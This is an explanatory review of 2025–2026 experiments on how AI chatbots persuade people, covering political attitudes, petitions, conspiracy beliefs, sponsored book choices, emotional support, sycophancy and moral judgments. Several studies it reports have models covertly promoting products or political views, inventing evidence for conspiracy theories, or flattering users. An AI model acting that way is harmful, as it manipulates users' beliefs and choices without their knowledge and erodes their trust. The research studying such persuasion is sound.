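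Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation decision after about four and a half months. Any lasting effect from one 14-minute chat is still notable, and people who had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep it up for months. The effect of talking to the same system every day is unknown.

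### Quantity of information

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, including storytelling, appeals to moral values and the canvassers' technique. The instruction to provide information moved attitudes by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction to be persuasive. It also produced the most factual claims. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

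Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the explanation by delaying the AI's replies and shortening them to roughly the length of the debaters' messages. In their first experiment, the debaters had written 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day. If messages had averaged 60 words halfway through, for instance, they would ask for 48 from then on to bring the overall average to 54.

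The slower AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and about four points worse than the unrestricted AI. It made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI systems. Persuasiveness was related to the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 to 20 claims mattered about as much as going from 20 to 40.

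This is good evidence that quantity matters, but it's unclear how. The restriction changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of claims, and nobody has yet varied the number of claims alone, although it predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item.

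### Model size and training

Developers who can afford more computing power can train larger, more persuasive models, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the gain is modest. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant, made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

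OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make GPT-4o better at changing people's politics. The researchers deliberately tried to make models better at this, in two ways. Training open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations barely helped. A reward model, which is a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's view, worked better. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would move the person most.

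This added 2.3 points for open models, which started at 7.3, but only 0.6 points for commercial models, which started at 9.8. The researchers put the largest gain from post-training at 51%. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, improved by about that much, from roughly 6 points to 9. It then matched the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. So someone could build a persuasive system without a leading developer's budget, and a developer's safeguards would not stop them.

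### Personal information

Many people worry that AI systems will persuade by exploiting what they know about each person. A widely reported experiment by Salvi and colleagues seemed to support this. According to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear result, and raised the odds of changing someone's opinion by 81%. These look like the same result expressed in two ways, since an 81% increase in the odds turns an even chance into about a 64% chance. Without the personal information, GPT-4 had no substantial advantage.

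The larger experiments found that personalisation had a much smaller effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine further details such as age, gender and party. They tried using this information in the instructions, in training and in the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

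The larger experiments deserve more weight, but they don't show that tailoring is useless. Even a chatbot that knows nothing about a person beforehand responds to what they say in conversation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) proposes that this is why chatbots can persuade believers in conspiracy theories, who often know a lot about their theory and have their own reasons for accepting it, which a standard rebuttal may not address. Conversations are more persuasive than written messages, which is consistent with this idea, though they also give a model more room for facts. The 2025 experiments suggest that a file of personal data adds little to what people reveal by talking.

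### Arguing back less

People may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Everyone talked to a language model instructed to argue against their position, but some thought their partner was a person and others thought it was an AI.

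Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used words such as "but" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to convince something whose opinion they believe is fixed. By not arguing, they also miss the chance to remind themselves why they held their view.

To test the explanation, Tomaino and Jung told some participants that the AI could change its mind, and gave others the goal of persuading their partner. In both cases people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

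Other research on whether it matters that people know the persuader is an AI has had mixed results:

- Tormala and Lu, whose work Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes, found that people were more open to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. They attribute this to people seeing AI as better informed and less biased. But these were messages, the format in which Tomaino and Jung's effect disappeared.
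- The researchers who wrote Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* found little evidence that an AI's identity as the source made it persuasive.
- PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment with 955 people in which GPT-4o weakened dubious beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI.
- In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. However, FBK Magazine notes that the cause could run the other way, with people deciding that their opponent was an AI after it had changed their mind.

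People's tendency to argue back less with an AI is therefore probably a smaller influence than the quantity of information, and it may depend on the topic. It can't easily explain why human persuaders were also more persuasive when they made more claims. It could still have contributed to the AI's lead over the debaters, because participants may have guessed whether they were talking to an AI. They rated the slower AI as more human than the fast one, so they may have argued with it more. Shorter and slower messages also gave them more time to think of objections.

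### Petitions and other actions

People can say they agree with a cause and never act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to try to persuade 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

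Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also made people more likely to direct a donation to the organisation behind the petition. Its effect on how much people worked for the cause, by clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money, was less certain. They clicked slightly more, but a single petition about child poverty accounted for part of the increase, and the rest could have been chance.

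The size of the effect on people's attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on their actions. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and those that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

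Information was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. Participants' reports of how much they had learned closely tracked the change in attitudes but had no clear relationship with signing.

A moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected, because these correlations come from only 15 and 8 conditions, and every strategy worked fairly well for signatures, which left little variation to explain. The researchers also found that attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI that gets supporters to sign is helping them act on a preference they already have rather than giving them a new one.

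The finding also limits what the debating results can show. A model that beats champions at changing people's ratings may not have the same lead at changing their behaviour. It did have a large lead in the donation experiment, but there the researchers told it to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy they had chosen because it worked for changing what people do.

### Persuasion and accuracy

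If AI systems persuade by supplying information, it matters whether the information is true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web access rate 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, which were similar. It judged 81% of the claims to be accurate. The most persuasive systems did worse:

- When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.
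- This version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.
- The reward model made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.
- The combinations that the researchers judged most persuasive produced 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

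The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce more claims may run out of reliable ones.

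People also had trouble telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that both were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that the partner had lied. Mercier's account of how people filter what they hear may still be right about ordinary conversation. But nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and fluent, specific claims give a listener few obvious reasons to be suspicious.

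### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories provide a stricter test of whether truth gives a persuader an advantage, because nearly all of them are false. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) gave grounds for optimism, finding that a conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a chosen theory by about 20% among 2,190 believers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked whether chatbots could also increase belief in conspiracy theories.

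Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory. The researchers did not include a control group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who discussed something else.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The ordinary version had similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants thought the model promoting the theory had better arguments and more new information than the one debunking it, and talking to it raised their trust in AI more.

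Debunking had some advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the other group. The difference was larger for what people were willing to share. In the final experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion increased it by at most 9. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

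Corrections also worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, then had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. But this correction came immediately, from people who admitted to the deception, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive one.

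The researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims it made when promoting a theory fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking worked about as well as before. Promotion had less effect partly because the model did not argue for the theory in 15% of those conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. But promotion was also weaker when the model did argue for the theory.

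This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that false claims add nothing to persuasion, but the subject matter may explain the difference. On most political questions, a model can find plenty of true claims to support either side, so it has little need to invent any. It has much less true evidence to use when arguing that the government is hiding something in aircraft trails.

Newer models responded very differently when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that usually doesn't follow this kind of instruction.

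Even a model that says only true things can mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the promotion conversations still raised belief by more than 10 points. Fact-checkers who looked at each claim separately would find little to correct.

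## Do AI systems change what people want, or only what they believe?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy without wanting anything new. Several studies from 2026 measure people's wants more directly, by looking at what they choose, whom they would rather confide in and which moral principles they apply. Chatbots shifted all of these, sometimes without anyone telling them to persuade. In the largest shifts, though, people seem mainly to have changed their beliefs about the options. The best evidence of a deeper change comes from a small study of moral dilemmas, in which most of the shift remained two weeks later.

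### Two routes to the same opinion

Suppose a town is planning a bypass. One resident wants quieter streets, which she values at 100, and wants to keep a nearby wood, which she values at 40. The bypass would destroy the wood, and she thinks it has a 30% chance of making the streets quieter. If she weighs each outcome by its probability, the bypass is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 to her, so she opposes it.

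A chatbot then shows her some traffic studies, and she raises her estimate to 60%. The bypass is now worth 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 to her, so she supports it. Her final wants, the things she wants for their own sake, haven't changed. The chatbot could instead have persuaded her to care less about the wood. If she valued the wood at only 10, the bypass would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, and she would give the same answer in a survey.

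AI models seem to change political opinions mainly by supplying factual claims, which suggests that they mostly change what people believe rather than what they want. If those claims are false, a correction may undo the change, as it might for the shopper who gave up fluoride.

People may also just give the answer that the chatbot seems to promote or the researchers seem to want. A later follow-up helps rule this out, but it doesn't show whether people's beliefs or wants changed, because a change in either can last.

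Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tried to estimate how much persuasion new information could account for. In their third experiment, people first said which outcomes they wanted, such as faster AI development or more public trust in AI. They then saw part of the information about three policy proposals and chatted with a persuader who tried to get them to pick a particular one. The persuader was either another participant or o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers then worked out which proposal each person would have picked if they had taken in the facts but still wanted the same outcomes.

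o3 succeeded in 66% of its games, but the facts alone would have been enough in only 12%. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the persuaders were probably changing how much weight people gave to the different outcomes.

However, the second experiment gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers told people what to want and paid them a bonus for choosing accordingly, so their wants had little room to change. The gap for o3 was still 49 percentage points, compared with 54 in the third experiment. One reason for the gap is that the calculation assumed people would stick with their first choice if another proposal was equally good, but they often switched to one that suited them just as well or better. Changed wants might explain the extra five points, but so might chance, since the third experiment had only 41 games for o3. The researchers also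 discarded 224 of that experiment's 422 games because people's initial choices didn't match the wants inferred from the survey, which suggests that a short survey gives only a rough idea of what someone wants.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured choices instead of opinions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it after the experiment. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

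The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average score.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
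| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference to how often participants chose sponsored books until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. That instruction led about two in five participants to choose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen something else. All five models had similar effects. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, although those who did could usually say which book it had favoured.

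To find out how much participants valued their choices, the researchers offered them $1 to give up the book. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30% to 39% of participants, depending on the condition, kept theirs. Persuasion had no detectable effect on this share. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since people who had merely gone along with a suggestion would have readily taken the money.

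That seems too strong. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as attached to their books as everyone else, but nobody was very attached. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. People in the chatbot conditions enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The offer also tested only whether people preferred the book to a dollar. Someone who did could still have preferred the book they would have picked without the chatbot.

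The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell by 3.2 points among those whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first, and barely changed among those who had used the search engine. Some people may have resented the manipulation, while others may have stopped believing the chatbot's praise. Most of those who had first kept their book did so again, but learning that a chatbot promoted a book doesn't tell you whether you'd like it.

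The chatbots' tactics suggest that they mostly changed beliefs. Raising doubts about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly best predicted that someone would choose a sponsored book. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was a weaker predictor. Almost every chatbot praised the sponsored books lavishly, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the praise mattered. The chatbots also chose their own tactics, so other features of the conversations might explain why people chose the sponsored books.

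Still, a chatbot can lead a reader who wants a gripping thriller to the sponsored one without changing the reader's taste. It only has to make that book sound gripping and mention that the alternative starts slowly. Participants had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, so they had little else to go on. Some may also have accepted the recommendation because they didn't much mind which book they got. The experiment took about 11 minutes, so it isn't known how long any effect would last. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to expensive purchases, or to shoppers who use the same assistant repeatedly and learn to trust or distrust it.

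### Sponsorship labels

Even if chatbots lead people to sponsored products by changing their beliefs, telling people about the sponsorship may not prevent it. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored" throughout. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower in this group than in the group without the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. They had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a modest benefit. But more than half of the people who were warned still chose a sponsored book.

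Even with labels, the average detection score was only 35%. The researchers suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge what the chatbot was telling them. The labels marked the sponsored books, but the most effective tactics involved the unsponsored ones. A shopper who discounts the praise for a labelled book may still believe that the unlabelled ones are dull. In some conversations, the chatbot also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

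A chatbot that hid its intent was harder to detect but less persuasive, because it described the other books more fairly. A company trying to sell the most sponsored books would therefore have done better with the labelled chatbot. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but not enough, and suggest separating the system that makes recommendations from the one that promotes products.

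### Choosing an AI to confide in

In the next set of experiments, the AI had no instructions to persuade. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their preference, to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners were told to be supportive.

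Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Most of this difference seems to come from a shift among the people who talked to a human. Among those 415 people, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% beforehand to 45.5%. Among the 529 who talked to an AI, it barely changed, from about 68% to 70.1%. The questions before and after were worded slightly differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that talking to a friendly stranger for five minutes changed more people's preferences than talking to a chatbot did.

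Changes in belief could explain much of this. Beforehand, people expected humans to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental. Those who talked to a human then rated humans 1.2 points less judgmental on a 7-point scale. Those who talked to an AI rated its emotional support 1.1 points higher than they had expected. People may have wanted the same things from a listener throughout and learned which kind of listener could provide them. The researchers didn't ask again how much each quality mattered, so they can't rule out a change in wants.

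A preference stated just after a chat may not last, so Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

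| Conversation topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Every group in the study used AI, but the non-personal group is a useful comparison. Its preferences hardly changed, so a month of getting used to ChatGPT was apparently not enough to make people want to confide in it. The open-ended group, which is closest to ordinary use, moved clearly towards AI, even though only about a tenth of its conversations involved emotional support. After adjustment for the groups' different starting points, only the personal group had moved away from humans significantly more than the non-personal group.

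The move towards AI could again come from learning what an AI is like to talk to, but this doesn't explain the move away from humans as easily. Participants could select both options, so someone who discovered that ChatGPT was a good listener could have kept choosing people too. Some may have come to care more about what a chatbot offers, such as availability at any hour. Others may have concluded that humans compared badly, or just selected the option they now used most. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

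The study also has no follow-up after the month ended, and it measured what people said they would choose instead of whom they talked to. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than half completed enough of the study to be included. Those who disliked chatting with ChatGPT every day were presumably more likely to drop out, which could make the average shift look larger than it would be among everyone who enrolled.

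### Agreeable chatbots and ordinary friends

Participants in the 28-day study were more likely to prefer AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. But people who had more to confide may also have prompted more of these responses. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) controlled how the AI responded to test the effect of one such behaviour, sycophancy, which here means actively affirming whatever the user thinks.

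In a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, some discussed personal problems with a chatbot four times a week, while a comparison group had no conversations. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot users to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. People who talked to the sycophantic version came closer to treating it as an alternative to friends and family. The gap between how inclined they were to seek advice from people close to them and from the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group (0.19 SD). This effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks, but the researchers did not check whether it continued after the conversations stopped.

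The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent just as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. But they felt much more understood by the AI, which narrowed the gap between the AI and other people, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

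If that explanation is right, this may be a change in wants. People may have begun to expect more from their friends, apparently without having learned anything bad about them. Someone who gets used to instant agreement may find an ordinary conversation disappointing even though the friend is as kind as ever. Similarly, in a separate experiment, people who had a single chat with the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

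However, the evidence for this is modest. The differences are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Satisfaction is also not the same as preference, and people's social lives did not detectably change. The analyses can't establish which feeling caused which effect, because the researchers could not vary the feelings separately. The researchers also chose situations in which the user's plans might be unwise, which made a difference between the chatbots more likely.

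People seem to like the sycophantic style. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This reflects a preference people already had. It also means a chatbot could have these effects on its users without anyone forcing it on them.

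Personalisation is another possible influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had information from a long questionnaire, and a third had no prior information. People felt closer to the chatbot every day and found it more competent and useful, but none of this depended on personalisation. By the end, users of every version were also more accepting of people seeking friendship or care from a chatbot and sharing intimate information with it.

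These last answers concern what is acceptable for people in general, and someone can approve of chatbot friendships without wanting one. Becoming more comfortable with a chatbot could also reflect a belief about how well it works. The study had no group that answered the questions without talking to a chatbot, so answering them repeatedly may have contributed to the changes. The researchers last measured the answers on the fifth day, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

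Personalisation had some effect on how people felt about seeking advice. The researchers report that people who used the standard version or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those who used the questionnaire version did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a file seems less human and so is less likely to replace a friend. People who used either personalised version also ended the week less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than those who used the standard one. So even repeated use doesn't simply make people want more of what the AI provides.

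### Moral dilemmas

People can be mistaken about the qualities of a book or a listener, but a moral dilemma states the facts, so a change of answer is less likely to come from new information. Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift people's answers to such dilemmas in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). They built one chatbot that argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they would produce more good than harm, and another that argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

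In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without AI. A harmful act would do more good than harm in only half of the dilemmas, so the researchers could compare the two halves to score deontology and utilitarianism separately. People who reject harm in both halves score high on deontology, while those who accept it only when it does more good than harm score high on utilitarianism.

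Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle:

| Chatbot and inclination | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot, deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

These shifts are large, at roughly one standard deviation. About 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained after two weeks. The study had no control group without a chatbot, but repetition alone can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a similar result from Teng and colleagues, who found that five minutes with a chatbot designed to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while a neutral chat had none.

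Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting effect as evidence that people had internalised the principles instead of merely complying. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they could have remembered what they had decided with the chatbot and stuck to it. New dilemmas in the final round would have tested this better. About a fifth of the original 160 participants also dropped out.

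In the second study, the researchers assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to judge the dilemmas alone, then asked everyone about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including mandatory vaccination, abortion rights and government surveillance. The deontological chatbot again raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The researchers suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing are warier of endorsing any change. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what the consequences would be.

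If this is right, a chatbot can change people's political opinions without mentioning politics, by changing the principles they apply to it. But the policy result is indirect. It combines the chatbot's effect on moral scores with the link between those scores and policy opinions, so it does not by itself show that the chatbot lowered overall support for the policies. Participants also answered the policy questions straight after the dilemmas, so there is no evidence that the effect on policy opinions lasted.

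Philosophers disagree about whether a moral judgment is a belief or something closer to a desire. A person can also sincerely judge that an act is right without wanting to do it. The study therefore shows that chatbots can shift something more general than an opinion about one option, but it doesn't necessarily show that people wanted different things afterwards.

### Values that shift for a few minutes

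Rahman and colleagues measured people's values more directly. They asked 200 Americans to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how similar they were to each person. For the second of three dilemmas, some participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

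After talking to a model, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who read the summary did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 6-point scale (about 0.4 to 0.5 SD). The change came mostly from values such as achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others. Conversations took a few minutes longer than reading, so the extra thinking time might explain some of the difference. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

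The researchers distinguish a person's lasting values from those that are active during a particular decision. On this view, the conversation temporarily made personal success more prominent in people's minds but did not make them more ambitious. The contrast with the moral dilemma study might mean that an AI has to argue for something to cause a lasting change, although the two studies measured different things. A temporary shift would still matter to someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer and accepts it before the effect wears off.

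## Does AI persuasion carry over from experiments to ordinary use?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers decide what the conversation is about and pay people to have it. Outside an experiment, people choose what to talk to chatbots about, and they rarely choose politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warned in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

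*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. A chatbot slipped political arguments into everyday conversations with 3,160 people for eight weeks and barely changed their views. A single conversation of the usual experimental kind had about ten times the effect. The earlier experiments therefore probably overstate how much a chatbot can change political views in ordinary use. They may be a better guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot which laptop to buy or whether to leave a partner, because that person has already raised the subject.

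### Eight weeks of hints

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and most of the other features of products like ChatGPT. They recruited users by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning a trip. They could also import their preferences from an AI system they already used. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups.

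| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated topic |
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue about universal basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Chatbot openly argues about universal basic income |

Universal basic income (UBI) is a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because many Americans have no firm view on it and it is easy to bring up when someone mentions jobs, money or AI. Both persuasive chatbots argued against the view each participant already held. The covert one was instructed to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For example, if a supporter of UBI asked about automation, the answer might include a sentence on why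 UBI would be a poor response to automation.

After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved people's views by 0.034 SD in the direction it argued, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a yes/no vote, which the covert chatbot shifted by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The covert chatbot's effect on the vote could easily be chance, and its effect on views is only just distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

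The comparison favours the overt conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. They had planned a follow-up four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If it had faded over a month as much as the effect of talking to GPT-4o did in the 2025 experiments, the single conversation would still have had about four times the effect of eight weeks of hints.

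### Why the hints did so little

Many people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention UBI, which it raised in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had seen it come up. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned at least once. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

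UBI was also easy to bring up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%. Abortion came up in only 0.04%, so a chatbot with hidden instructions about it would have had almost no opportunity to follow them. Immigration came up in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

But the scarcity of openings explains only part of the result, because the people who did get the message hardly moved either. To estimate the effect on them, the researchers divided the average effect by the proportion of people the instruction had reached. They counted only people who had received an argument for the intended side, since some mentions of UBI were neutral or hedged. The instruction had raised that proportion by 51 percentage points:

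0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The exact figure is 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The calculation assumes that the instruction didn't affect people who never received an argument, which seems reasonable.

The most likely reason is that the chatbot wrote so little about UBI, a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt chat. If AI systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, a brief remark in an answer about something else should be much less persuasive.

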